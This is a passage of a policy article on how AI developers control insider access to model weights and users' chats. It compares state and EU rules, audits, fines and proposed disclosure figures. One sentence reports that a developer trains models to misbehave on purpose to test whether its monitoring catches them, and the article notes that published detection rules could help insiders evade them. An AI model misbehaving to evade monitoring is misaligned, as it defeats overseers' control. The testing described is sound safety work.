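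All three laws also require companies to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. But the theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or bodily injury. If an employee sold a model to a foreign government and nobody got hurt, the company might not have to tell the state. The European code gives companies five days to report serious security breaches, including the theft of weights, whether or not anyone is injured. But it refers to breaches that the model's "involvement" led to, so an employee taking the weights out on a disk might not qualify.

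The law firm Akerman observes that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that a company follows its own framework. An earlier version of California's bill would have required independent audits starting in 2030, but lawmakers removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that New York's lawmakers also dropped an audit requirement.

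Illinois kept one. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law in July 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later. Under Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audit works as follows:

1. Each year the company hires an outside auditor with expertise in frontier AI safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
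2. The auditor gets all the material reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may insist that the auditor read it on the premises and take no copies.
3. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and assesses its internal controls in detail.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

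Such an audit is better than a policy statement because someone outside the company compares its promises with its practice. But the auditor checks the company against its own framework, much as a SOC 2 auditor tests the controls the company chose. If the framework doesn't limit how many people can access the weights, the auditor may have no failure to report. A good auditor could still include the number of people with access in the assessment of internal controls, but the company could then try to redact it on cybersecurity grounds.

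The fines are small for companies of this size. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists New York's maximum fines as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists the same limits for Illinois. For a company just above the revenue threshold, a first fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

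| Rules | Dates | Duty on insiders' access to weights | Who checks | Limits staff reading of chats? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Act applies from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | Register of copies, six-monthly access checks, background checks | The AI Office receives a report | No |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework | No regular outside audit | No |
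| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish and follow a detailed framework | A new state office; no required audit | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | Publish and follow a framework | An independent auditor, every year | No |

Rules that California's privacy regulator adopted in 2025 require large businesses that handle a lot of personal data to undergo annual cybersecurity audits, with the first reports due in 2028. Chats can contain a great deal of personal data, and the audits cover whether each person's access to such data is limited to what their job requires. But the company sends the regulator a certificate that it completed the audit, not the report, so users won't learn how many people could open their chats.

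The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator working on site could ask to see that day's access list, which would be harder for the company to clean up beforehand than records for an annual audit. This would help users' privacy only if the evaluators had the authority to check who reads chats.

### What companies could report about insiders

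Companies often use a new model internally long before the public can. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it, and OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months. During such periods, some employees can use a very capable model, perhaps without its usual safeguards, while outsiders don't know it exists.

The three state laws require large developers to send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The laws specify little about what the summaries should contain. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard that would suit California, New York and the EU. It organises the evidence about insiders by means, motive and opportunity.

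For means, the company would report how much more harm an employee could do with the internal model than with a public one. For motive, it would describe background checks for sensitive jobs, list breaches of security rules, including those where nobody meant harm, and say how many people it had flagged as possible risks. For opportunity, it would report roughly how many employees and contractors have each type of access, such as using the model, training it further or reaching its weights. It would also say how many can use versions with weaker safeguards, how it logs their work, and whether sensitive actions need more than one person's approval.

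Delaney and colleagues also want companies to set out the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and to explain anything they leave out. Without that explanation, a reader can't tell whether an omission was deliberate.

In their published reports, companies disclose much less about people than about models. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that sophisticated insiders "remain out of scope" for its ASL-3 protections, because defending against them required more investment in security than it had made. The admission is useful, but readers can't tell from it whether 20 people or 500 could copy the weights.

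Anthropic has been more open about its models' behaviour than about insider access. The same report describes how it trains models to misbehave on purpose, to see whether its monitoring catches them. In an April 2026 update on Mythos Preview, it disclosed a training mistake that may have affected how the model reasons, and said it didn't know how much. Delaney and colleagues write that their recommendations go beyond industry practice "particularly around insider threats", which is consistent with this difference in openness.

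Even this standard wouldn't help someone worried about private chats. It covers only insiders who could misuse, steal or alter models, so a company could follow every recommendation without revealing how many people read users' conversations.

### Four numbers nobody seems to publish

Four figures would answer most of an outsider's questions about access. No major developer appears to publish any of them:

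| Question | Closest public information |
|---|---|
| How many people can open users' chats? | OpenAI refers to "a limited number" of staff, plus service providers; leaked documents show it hiring hundreds of contractors to read prompts |
| How many times a year does someone open a chat? | A lawsuit alleges that strangers review "millions" of OpenAI conversations |
| How many of those openings were improper? | None |
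| How many people can copy the weights? | Anthropic limits access to a list of people, but doesn't give its length |

Companies would have to define each figure carefully. A count of "people who can open chats" should include administrators who can give themselves access, suppliers' staff, and researchers who can read chats in training data. Raters who work through a queue should be counted separately from engineers who can search for anyone by name.

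The number of improper openings means little without a fifth figure, the number of openings the company checked. A company that reports zero may not have checked any. If it checks 1,000 openings chosen at random out of a million a year and finds nothing wrong, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 improper openings a year. A company that reports 40 cases after checking every opening may be much safer than one that reports zero. If companies published only the number of improper openings, they could look better by checking fewer.

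OpenAI and Anthropic already publish how many requests for users' data they receive from governments. They could also publish how often their own employees open users' conversations, using the access logs they say they keep, though it would be harder to count how often employees open chats that have been copied into training data.

### The case for keeping the numbers secret

Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies give regulators their reporting on insiders in a confidential annex. A detailed account of access rules, monitoring and vetting could help a dishonest employee get around them. For the same reason, companies rarely publish the results of tests in which experts try to break into their systems.

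The risk of helping people misuse or steal data is a good reason for a company to keep its detection methods secret. If it published which searches trigger an alert, an employee planning to look up an ex-partner would avoid those searches. The risk is a weaker reason to hide totals, such as how many people can open chats. A thief can't learn names or passwords from that number, and a spy agency can already find many of the relevant engineers on LinkedIn.

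The number of people who can copy a model's weights is more sensitive. If a company disclosed that only 12 people could, a foreign government would know that each of them was worth a great deal of effort to target. A range would reveal less. US companies already report the number of some secret national security demands in bands such as 0 to 499, and an AI developer could publish that fewer than 50 people can copy its weights. Customers would learn nearly as much from that as from the exact number.

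The share of openings that the company checks is the hardest case. If the company publishes that it checks one in 1,000, an employee tempted to read one stranger's chat will know that a check is unlikely. But staff may well have guessed this already, and the company could fix this by checking more. At a company that checks most openings, publishing the figure would probably deter people, as the same-day email did at the hospital.

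Confidential reporting to a regulator avoids most of these risks, but users then can't compare companies, and they have to trust that somebody competent reads the reports. An outside auditor could check the exact figures and publish only ranges and sample results. For example, the auditor could report that between 200 and 500 people could open consumer chats last year, and that two of 1,000 randomly chosen openings had no valid reason. Publishing those findings would be very unlikely to help anyone steal anything.
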